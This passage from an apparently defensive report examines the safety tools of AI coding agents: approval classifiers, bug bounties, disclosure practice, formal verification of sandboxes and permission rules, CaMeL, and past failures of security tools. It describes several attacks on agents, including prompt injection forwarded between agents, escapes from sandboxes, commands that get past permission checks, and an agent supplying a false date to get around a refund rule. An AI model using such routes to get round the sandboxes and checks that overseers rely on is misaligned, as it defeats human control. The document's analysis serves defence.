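The typical user is the right comparison for choosing a default setting, and auto mode clearly does better. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

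An individual deciding whether to rely on auto mode needs to compare it with their own reviewing, because the average tester's 13.6% doesn't measure how well a careful reviewer performs. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Comparing decisions one at a time also leaves out how many actions the agent takes. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude working for hours, and among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes. If the agent takes ten times as many actions in a night as it would with a person approving each one, a classifier that misses dangerous actions a third as often as that person still lets through more than three times as many in total. A fairer test would randomly assign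 users to the two modes and compare the harm done over a week of work.

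## Bug bounties and the disclosure of faults

Outsiders privately reported many of the faults described so far to the developers, including several in Codex, Cowork and sandbox-runtime. Developers encourage such reports with bug bounties, programmes that pay for them. An unclaimed bounty might also give users some evidence that a safety tool is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on who looked for faults and what the programme's rules reward.

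### From report to public notice

Suppose a researcher finds that a command in an agent's sandbox can write outside the project folder. They first check the programme's scope, the developer's list of the products and kinds of fault that qualify. They then send a private report, usually through a company that runs bounties for many developers. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and OpenAI uses Bugcrowd. Anthropic requires a working demonstration that its staff can reproduce, and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days.

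The developer's staff then triage the report. They reproduce the fault, decide whether it is in scope and how serious it is, and check whether they already know about it. Developers normally pay a bounty only to the first person who reports a fault, and Anthropic pays a single bounty for several faults with the same underlying cause. A fault also counts as known if the developer's staff found it first, which is why Anthropic closed Guan's report on the wildcard fault as a duplicate.

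If the report qualifies, the developer pays the researcher and repairs the fault. The developer can then choose to disclose the fault publicly through a line in the release notes, an advisory that lists the affected versions, or a CVE.

### Why a quiet bounty proves little

A developer pays an auditor to examine agreed parts of a product, whether or not they contain faults, and the auditor can list everything examined. A bounty pays only for faults, so researchers look where they expect the best return on their time and don't report unsuccessful searches. If a bounty has produced no reports about a network proxy, that doesn't show whether anyone has examined it.

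Duplicate reports could help estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method works for faults. If one group finds *a* faults, a second group working independently finds *b*, and *m* are the same, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. With 20 faults, 15 faults and 10 in common, the estimate is 30. The two groups have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. Even so, a developer would tell users more by publishing its duplicate counts than by publishing only the number of faults it had fixed.

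### What the programmes cover and pay

In May 2026 Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme and moved all reports to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Under the bounty's terms of 7 May, Anthropic still accepted reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates because it was working on a single repair for all of them. Repairing the common cause is better than patching each case, but until the repair is finished, researchers have little financial reason to look for more of these faults.

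Anthropic excludes faults that arise when a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking and another program then runs an edited file. It holds the user responsible for these. Cursor repaired fairly similar faults when Pillar Security reported them, so behaviour recorded as a fault in one product may never be recorded in another.

Anthropic treats faults in a research preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month after launch, which presumably means lower rewards. Cowork and auto mode both began as research previews. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to add a warning to its documentation, although a clear warning can be what a user needs to understand a tool's limits.

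Prompt injection is hard to cover in a bug bounty because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March that accepts prompt injections against its agents only if they work at least half the time. The programme covers Codex and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Faults that give someone access beyond their permissions go to OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty, which pays up to $100,000 according to DIGIT.

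The 50% rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but it also excludes some attacks that matter. If an attack works one time in five and the attacker hides it in a repository that ten programmers open with their agents, the chance that it works on at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Google has excluded some prompt injection faults from rewards by listing them as known issues. In November 2025 it did this for data theft and code execution through the browser agent in Antigravity, its coding product, as Willison noted. Google did pay for a fault in Antigravity's Secure Mode, the setting a cautious user would choose. CyberScoop reports that Pillar disclosed it on 6 January 2026 and that Google patched it on 28 February, 53 days later.

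Google's bounty program for AI products has three tiers. SecurityWeek reports that Jules, a coding agent, is in the middle tier and that the highest base reward, $20,000, is for attacks on flagship products such as the Gemini app. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the overall maximum at $30,000 and reports that Google had paid more than $430,000 for faults in AI products over the previous two years.

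Anthropic's list of exclusions does not mention sandbox escapes, and OpenAI paid Pillar for its Codex finding. In 2024, OpenAI excluded code that ran inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox, because the feature was meant to run code, and required evidence from anyone claiming an escape. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found this rule more useful than OpenAI's official documentation. A bounty's scope can therefore show users where a developer thinks its security boundary lies, even if the product's manual doesn't.

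Most of these programmes also limit what researchers may publish. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a fault exists until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for doing so. It does let them report similar faults to other companies. When OpenAI started its first bounty in 2023, it forbade researchers to publish the faults they submitted. TechTarget noted at the time that researchers had long disliked such terms, partly because they let companies fix faults silently.

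### Faults that outsiders have reported

Anthropic learned through its disclosure programme of the three Claude Code faults that took effect before the user had accepted the trust prompt. All three had the same structure, and Anthropic now advises other developers to be as wary of accepting connections from the same computer, opening a project or loading its settings as they are of requests from the internet.

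Three reports of the same kind of mistake over about half a year suggest a weakness in relying on bounties. A researcher can collect a reward for one example and move on. After the first report, an auditor or Anthropic itself could have listed everything Claude Code reads before the prompt appears and checked each item.

Another common group of faults involves commands that an agent may run without asking permission because they supposedly only read data. According to Plaskett, many of the faults reported to Anthropic were ways to make such commands write files or run programs. He also found that a fault in one agent often appeared in others because their developers had made similar design choices.

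Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on a larger scale. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference, they counted their reports on 22 coding products and the CVEs that followed. They sorted the faults into commands that got past permission checks, access to protected files, and sandbox escapes.

| Product | Command faults | File faults | Sandbox escapes | All reports | CVEs |
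|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 other products | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Total | 26 | 42 | 13 | 81 | 17 |

The researchers' closing figures are slightly higher, at "81+" reports and 18 CVEs. Ten of the 17 CVEs in the table were only reserved, meaning that they had numbers but no public entries yet, so a search of the catalogue at the time would have found entries for only seven of the 81 reports.

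Codex had no CVEs despite ten reported faults, so a customer who compared products by CVE count would have ranked it above Claude Code, which had three. Those three may reflect how Anthropic files CVEs more than how secure its code is. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that an agent with few CVEs probably has more than a few vulnerabilities.

The report counts aren't a ranking either, because they depend on how long the researchers spent on each product and may include reports that the developer didn't accept as faults. Some developers disagreed that attacks starting from a prompt injection were serious. The large developers mostly fixed faults quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, so some CVE entries may have appeared since.

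The two researchers earned about $50,000 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor, or roughly $1,000 for each report on those companies' products. Google paid $250,000 for a single escape through KVM. If developers can buy reports of faults in coding agents this cheaply, the faults are probably still easy to find.

### Repairing faults without notice

Guan complained that Anthropic had repaired faults in sandbox-runtime without telling Claude Code users. Pillar later made a similar complaint about the coding agent OpenCode. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reported that OpenCode had silently patched a fault that let attackers run code remotely, and that people still on vulnerable versions did not know they were at risk.

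Part of the case for silence is that if most copies update themselves within days, most users are safe before they would have read a notice. A notice may also help attackers, who can learn from it which release to compare with the previous one while some people still run the old version.

Automatic updates close the hole, but they can't undo whatever happened while it was open. Users who never hear of a hole, as with sandbox-runtime, have no reason to search their logs or replace passwords. Updates can also arrive late, as they did for the engine in arrakis. People choosing between tools can't judge a developer's record if the faults are missing from it.

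Publishing the details of a fault can help attackers, so when Anthropic finds faults in other people's software, it waits after a patch before publishing full technical details. The wait is 45 days until the end of 2026, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens it to 30 days from January 2027. The risk is a reason to delay the technical details, but users can act without them. On the day of the repair, a developer could publish the affected versions and settings, the severity of the fault, and what users should do, then explain the mechanism a month later.

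Attackers can learn from even a short notice that a release contains something worth finding. That is useful to them when the software is closed and each release has hundreds of changes, but much less so when the code is open source, since anyone can already read the changes. Whether to publish a notice also depends on the fault. The developer should tell users about a fault that could have exposed passwords or files, since they can do something about it and may have turned off their approval prompts because they trusted the tool.

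Anthropic also reports that different parties are finding the same faults more often as AI models improve, so a developer can't assume that a fault will stay private until someone announces it. Anthropic is therefore cutting the time it gives other developers before it publishes a fault from 90 days to 30 for serious faults and 45 for the rest. The limit remains seven days if attackers are already using the fault. Anthropic will agree on a longer schedule for software that is hard to repair.

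These limits apply to faults that Anthropic reports to others. The bounty's terms set no equivalent date after which a researcher who reports a fault in Claude Code may publish it. Anthropic could remove this imbalance by accepting the same 30-day and 45-day limits for its own products.

### Legal protection for researchers

People who test someone else's system can break the law even if they mean well. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

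Many bounties therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise to anyone who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to research and disclose faults under its policy, so the developer whose product is being tested judges the researcher's good faith. The policy includes the confidentiality rule, so a researcher who publishes without permission may lose the protection. The promise also doesn't bind other companies, and it doesn't stop Anthropic from suspending a researcher's account.

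Account suspension matters most for approval classifiers and other tools that depend on a model. To test one, a researcher has to send it many dangerous actions, which the developer's monitoring may flag as an attack.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to commit to not suing good-faith safety researchers or suspending their accounts. They also suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could decide who gets protected access, so that developers would not choose their own critics. Malicious users could call themselves researchers, so the proposal protects only people who follow disclosure rules and avoid harm. Someone still has to judge whether they did so in each disputed case.

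*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and a shared channel for sending each report to every developer it might affect. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's results from Black Hat Asia are a good argument for the shared channel, because they found each type of fault in many agents. Without one, researchers have to report the same fault to each developer separately.

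### Reports found or written by AI

AI-written reports were mostly a nuisance in 2025. That July, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, wrote that about a fifth of the year's reports to curl's bug bounty were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026.

Larger programmes soon had the same problem. In March 2026 Google reported a surge of AI-generated submissions to the bug bounty for its open source software. Some described imaginary ways to trigger a fault, while others identified real but harmless coding mistakes. Google demanded stronger proof and dropped some of the smaller rewards, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

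That wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of faults in the products themselves because the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Researchers can still use some of Google's other programmes, and Google promises an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub had already divided its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new submissions, according to SecurityWeek.

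Over the same period, AI models became much better at finding real faults. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, a benchmark on which models found under 20% of known vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic sells such models, but it also reports that they produce possible vulnerabilities faster than its staff can review them. In six months its models produced more than 29,000 in important software, and staff reviewed only about 6,000.

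Checking reports is now often harder than producing them, and developers are changing what they pay for. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Google has since lowered some individual rewards but expects to pay more in total in 2026. Anthropic requires researchers to confirm every fault before submitting it, and may close unproven reports written by AI.

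This makes it even harder for users to interpret a lack of published faults. A serious report may be waiting behind hundreds of worthless ones, or the programme may have stopped accepting reports of that kind. A developer could show whether this is happening by publishing how many reports it received, how many it confirmed, and how long the unresolved ones have been waiting.

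## What formal verification can prove

Tests and bounties can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, because testers try only some of the possible inputs. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof that covers every input, and a computer checks it. This suits sandboxes and permission systems, which apply fixed rules, better than approval classifiers, which make judgements. Four terms are needed to understand what such a proof establishes:

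- Specification: a statement in logic of what the program must do, or must never do.
- Model: a mathematical description of the program and of the things it interacts with.
- Proof: the steps that lead from the model to the specification. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle, checks each step.
- Trusted base: everything the proof assumes without establishing it, such as the accuracy of the model, the compiler, the processor and the proof assistant.

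A finished proof shows only that the model meets the specification. The installed program may still behave differently if something in the trusted base is wrong.

### A proof about an allowlist filter

Take a filter that decides whether a network request may leave a sandbox. Let *L* be the allowlist, a finite list of server names, and let read(*r*) be the server name that the filter reads in request *r*. Write [ ] for the empty list and *s* :: *T* for a list with first entry *s* followed by the list *T*. The whole filter is two lines:

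> permit([ ], *r*) = false
>
> permit(*s* :: *T*, *r*) = true if read(*r*) = *s*, and otherwise permit(*T*, *r*)

The specification has two properties. The first is that every permitted request names a listed server, and the second is that an empty list permits nothing. In logic, ∀ means "for all", → means "if … then" and ∈ means "is in":

> (1) ∀*L* ∀*r*: permit(*L*, *r*) = true → read(*r*) ∈ *L*
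>
> (2) ∀*r*: permit([ ], *r*) = false

Property (2) is the first line of the filter. The proof of (1) uses induction, which means showing that (1) holds for the empty list and still holds whenever the list gains an entry. With an empty list the filter permits nothing, so no request can violate (1). Now suppose (1) holds for *T*, and the filter permits *r* under the longer list *s* :: *T*. Either read(*r*) = *s*, which is in the longer list, or permit(*T*, *r*) = true. In the second case read(*r*) is in *T*, and therefore in the longer list. Adding entries one at a time produces every finite list, so (1) always holds.

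A filter that refused every request would satisfy both properties. A useful specification therefore also needs the converse of (1), that the filter permits every request naming a listed server.

The user, however, cares about where the data goes. Let contact(*r*) be the server that the computer connects to when it carries out the request. The user wants this:

> (3) ∀*L* ∀*r*: permit(*L*, *r*) = true → contact(*r*) ∈ *L*

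Property (3) follows from (1) if read(*r*) = contact(*r*) for every permitted request. The filter can't guarantee this, because the operating system makes the connection. If the filter reads a listed name and the operating system interprets the same text as an unlisted one, (1) and its proof are still correct, but the data goes to an unlisted destination. The wildcard fault in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime was a mismatch of this kind. A proof of (2) would also have been valid despite the empty-allowlist fault, because the program never switched the filter on when the list was empty.

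A designer can remove the first problem by having the filter interpret the address once and pass the result to the code that opens the connection. To rule out the second, engineers must also prove that sandboxed code can reach the network only through the filter. That proof relies on a model of the operating system's network code, and that model could be wrong, so verification shrinks the trusted base but never eliminates it.

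### Verified kernels and hypervisors

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware). The first proof established that its C code does what its specification describes. According to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*, that proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code. Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep one program from reading or altering another's data without permission. On some processors, other tools prove that the compiled program matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

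The seL4 proofs now exceed a million lines. Engineers completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026, according to the seL4 project. The verification still applies to only one processor core. Heiser expects the proof of a version for real-time systems in 2027.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, 1,200 lines of startup code, the hardware, and any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. An auditor can do more with this list than with a general assurance, since it shows which small pieces still need a human check.

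Users can't run a coding agent directly on seL4, because it has no file system, network software or drivers of its own. Programmers' tools need an ordinary operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser notes that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine and isolate it from other virtual machines, but the proof doesn't cover anything inside Linux.

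Amazon did something similar in its cloud by verifying only the small component that controls access to each virtual machine's memory. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and described the component as correct for all operations. Saidi's later account, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, is narrower. The verification covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. Customers should rely on the narrower description. Amazon says it plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which they need to do to compare the theorem with either description.

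The proof work on Firecracker, the microVM engine behind E2B's sandbox, is more modest. Amazon's engineers use a tool called Kani. They write something like an ordinary test but leave the input values unspecified, and Kani turns the code and the desired property into a formula. A solver then searches for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds for every input the engineers allowed. To handle loops, the engineers either limit the number of repetitions or supply a condition that holds on every pass.

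*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the verification of two parts of Firecracker. The first is the code that limits how much data a virtual machine can transfer each second. The engineers replaced the system clock with one that could return any sequence of times that never went backwards, and found a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. The second is the code for virtual devices, which reads memory that a hostile program can fill with anything, and here they found a way to crash Firecracker at startup.

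Formal verification can find faults that fuzzing misses. In an Amazon networking library, 16.8 million fuzzing runs missed a fault that Kani found in 20 seconds, because it appeared only near one boundary between message sizes. But proofs about two of Firecracker's components don't show that nothing can escape from it, and Kani can't handle code that runs several operations at once.

### Cedar and verified permission rules

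Permission systems are easier to verify than kernels because their logic is small. Cedar is an open source language developed at Amazon for writing rules about who can do what. Its developers modelled it in Lean and proved, among other things, that it denies any request no rule permits, that a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. So users don't have to know which rule comes first, as they do with Claude Code and Docker's agent tool.

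These proofs apply to the Lean model, which had 1,673 lines in 2024. Customers run a separate 15,693-line program written in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers feed millions of random requests to both and compare the answers. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proof work exposed 4 bugs and that testing found another 21. Delmas and colleagues later used Kani to find one more in the Rust program, a crash that the comparison with the model had missed. Cedar's design is thus formally verified, but the evidence for the shipped program is mostly very thorough testing.

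Amazon uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and blocks whatever the customer's rules don't permit. Customers can also have a solver analyse the rules for all possible requests. In one of Amazon's examples, an administrator adds a condition to an exception, and the analysis shows that the new rules permit more than the old ones, even though the change looks stricter.

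The gateway controls only the calls that go through it, so an agent that can reach a tool another way can avoid the rules. The gateway also has to rely on the agent for some facts. One sample rule blocks refunds on orders more than 90 days old, but it takes the order date from the tool call, which the model writes. Unless the refund service looks up the real date, an agent could get a forbidden refund without breaking the rule by supplying a false one. This is the same gap as the one between read(*r*) and contact(*r*).

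Several groups published verified rule systems for agents in 2026. *Tether* (2026) handles rules that depend on what the agent has already done, such as a rule that keeps secret data out of the agent's context. Either a model writes a Lean proof that the rules hold after any number of actions, or the system finds a sequence of actions that breaks them. The proof uses the same kind of induction as the allowlist proof.

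*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with permissions that run out when used. Widening such a permission can break a job if an early call uses up something a later call needs. On 51 changes to permissions, the paper's checks certified all 21 that kept the existing jobs working and none of the 30 that didn't. The proofs rely on an unverified translation layer written in Python. They also assume that calls happen one at a time, so they may not cover an agent that runs several subagents at once.

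### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses fixed rules to defend against prompt injection. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a file to the person named in some meeting notes. A privileged model receives only the request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the address and send the file. A quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address but can't use any tools.

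An ordinary program, the interpreter, then carries out the steps. It labels every value with its origin and checks the rules before each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Hostile text in the notes can change the address but can't add a step to the plan. Because the address is labeled as coming from the notes, a rule can stop the interpreter from sending a private file there.

CaMeL's structure protects the plan, so the protection should hold even against attacks that nobody has tried, as long as the interpreter works. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of prompt injection tests, but this is a measured rate, with the same limits as a classifier's miss rate.

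CaMeL's interpreter had no machine-checked proof. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that a similar harness enforces limits on where information can flow. The paper also reports tests of an agent built this way on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The theorem can still be correct, because the benchmark may count an attack as successful even if it doesn't break the information-flow limits. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rule checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score, an effect that a security proof would not show.

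All of CaMeL's protection depends on the user's request being trustworthy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows how this assumption fails when agents work together. A database agent reads a hostile instruction and passes it to a coordinating agent, which forwards it to an email agent. The first two agents treat it as untrusted data, but the email agent receives it as its user's request and puts it in the plan. The assumption would also have failed in Anthropic's exercise, where the employee ran the emailed prompt as their own request.

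### How much the exclusions matter

Nobody can write a complete specification of a safe agent. Heiser concedes that no proof can show that a specification has every property people expect, because those expectations are informal. *Intent Formalization* (2026) adds that only the user can say whether a specification is right. For example, no formula settles whether a user's consent to "clean up the old branches" covers a colleague's branch.

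This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a whole agent is "verified safe". It is a much weaker objection to proving that a sandboxed command can't reach an unlisted server, because that property can be stated in one line.

Excluding hardware and timing channels from a proof matters most to cloud providers that run different customers' code on the same processor. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes steps towards a proof about timing. The exclusion matters less on a programmer's laptop, because most of the reported failures in coding agents came from ordinary mistakes in filters, startup code and shared services, and a processor fault would threaten an unverified sandbox just as much.

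Frequent updates are a more serious problem, because a proof covers only one version of the code. Developers can rerun automated proofs after every change, as Amazon has done for Firecracker since 2022. Across the projects that use Kani, a run takes from under a minute to about 69 minutes. But if a change breaks the proof, someone has to repair it.

It therefore makes sense to verify a small component that rarely changes, such as the network filter, and let the rest of the agent change around it. But a new feature may bypass the component. If a developer adds a web tool that connects to the internet directly, the filter's proof will still pass every night, even though its assumption that all traffic goes through the filter is now false.

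### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the kernel. It also reports that several AI models proved four detailed properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes each, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

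AI has since completed much larger verification projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The next month, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the processor's instructions, in over three million lines.

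Verifying a kernel may still be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving the seL4 kernel's goals with an existing AI tool would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. That is $82,000 to $164,000 for each of the 11 person-years the original proof took, or roughly an engineer's annual salary. But a network filter is far smaller than a kernel, so cost is no longer a convincing reason for a developer to leave a filter unverified.

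Agent developers have started to use these methods. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude translate the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, into a formal model, which led to 16 fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome the result but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. They argue that the hard part is now choosing the model and the specification. Their company sells verification services, but independent results support their argument.

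*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and formally verified. One routine used a rule that was correct only for the smallest setting of an encryption standard. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same error, and only the standard's published test examples exposed it.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs that contained mistakes. Some of the specifications accepted the faulty programs, more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. A developer who asks a model to write a specification from existing code may therefore get a proof that the code does what it already does, including any mistakes.

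Proofs protect the code they cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break a compression library that AI agents had written and verified. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory faults in the library's own code, but they found one in the software that runs Lean programs. They also found a way to crash the library through a file reader that nobody had verified.

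### Reading the theorem

When a developer announces that a proof "is checked in Lean", an outsider first has to find out what the proof establishes. If the code compiles, Lean has accepted the proof of the statement in the code, which may differ from the announced one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes this point about mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its AI-generated results, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could have assumed so.

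A small change to a security theorem or its model can make the theorem miss the flaw it should catch. If the allowlist theorem began "for every non-empty list *L*", it would look reasonable and compile, but leave out the empty list, the case that exposed Claude Code users' networks. If the model used a single function for both read(*r*) and contact(*r*), property (3) would be easy to prove, but the dangerous assumption would be hidden. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists similar errors in AI-written specifications, including conditions that are always true.

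The reader also has to check the definitions behind the statement. The Xena blog describes a famous algebra theorem whose Lean statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author knows of nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. For a sandbox, the definitions would describe how the operating system opens connections, and an outsider would need to compare them with the real system.

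Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list is worth checking. For a certain input, the logical definition of one of Lean's text functions returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean accepted the proof. The list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

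An outsider can also test a specification by breaking the program. The old versions of sandbox-runtime are public, so anyone with a proof about the current version could reintroduce each fixed fault and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the theorem doesn't cover that fault.

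## How earlier security tools failed

Reintroducing an old fault shows whether a proof, audit, certification or test would have caught it. The six failures below involved security tools, or environments meant to contain AI agents, that their owners had some reason to think were sound. For each, it helps to know what the tool promised, which check it had passed, what failed, who discovered the failure, and which other check would have caught the fault. Heartbleed and the xz back door are part of the same history.

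### Protection that adds a way in

An antivirus program is meant to stop malicious files from harming a computer. It has to open those files to inspect them, so a mistake in the code that reads them can let whoever sent the file attack the computer.

Ormandy (2016), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for faults in widely used software, described several in the engine behind Symantec's and Norton's antivirus products. The products were vulnerable in their default settings. The engine ran with the highest privileges, and on Windows some of its file-reading code ran in the kernel. Receiving an email could be enough to trigger a fault, because the engine inspected files even if the user never opened them. Hackett (2016), in *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities*, counted 17 affected products for businesses and eight for consumers and small firms.

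One of these products, Symantec Endpoint Protection, had passed an official evaluation. According to sec-certs' *Symantec™ Endpoint Protection Version 12.1.2*, version 12.1.2 held a certificate from March 2013 to April 2018 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The certificate was at the second lowest of seven levels, which doesn't require evaluators to read the source code. *Enterprise EPP 2015 Test Report*, by the testing firm NSS Labs, also examined how well version 12.1 protected against attacks, but a product can do well on such a test and still be easy to attack itself.

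Symantec had built open source components into the engine and had not updated them for at least seven years, during which others had published dozens of faults in them. Comparing version numbers would have exposed this part of the problem. Fuzzing the engine might have found some of the new faults. Ormandy also recommended running such code in a sandbox, which would have limited the damage from faults that nobody found.

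Symantec fixed the faults quickly. eWeek reported that Project Zero gives companies 90 days before it publishes, and that Ormandy's account appeared on the same day as Symantec's advisory.

Ormandy called antivirus software a significant tradeoff, and the description also fits some agent safety tools. The background service that controlled Cowork's virtual machine on Windows had wide powers and accepted requests it should have refused. Before installing a safety tool, a user should therefore know what privileges it needs and whose data it reads.

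### Updates that skip the tests

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of intruders. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where it can see and block more, but where a crash brings down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a new file of detection rules that made computers crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The disruption was far out of proportion to that share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

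CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that the company introduced in February 2024. The rule type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for almost five months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules sent in July required that value, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read it.

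CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company trusted the July file because the rule type had passed a stress test in March, earlier rules had worked, and an automatic validator had approved the new rules. But the validator was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The 12 automated test cases used during development all had a wildcard in the last field, so none could reveal the fault.

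CrowdStrike also has each new version of the sensor certified for Windows under a Microsoft programme. The tests use the rule files current at the time of testing, so the certificate doesn't cover rules sent later. As a precaution, customers could keep their computers one or two versions behind the latest sensor, but this setting didn't delay the rule files.

Loading the new file on a few ordinary Windows machines would have exposed the fault before customers received it. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule this way, releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. It also checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor.

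Developers of AI agents can also change a safety tool without the user installing anything. An approval classifier's model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can replace it there, and the old model's test results may not hold for the new one. Anyone verifying such a tool has to ask which parts can change after the test and who tests those changes.

### An audit that examined something else

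DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Browsers accepted certificates from any issuer on their trusted list, so an intruder who controlled one issuer could impersonate almost any site.

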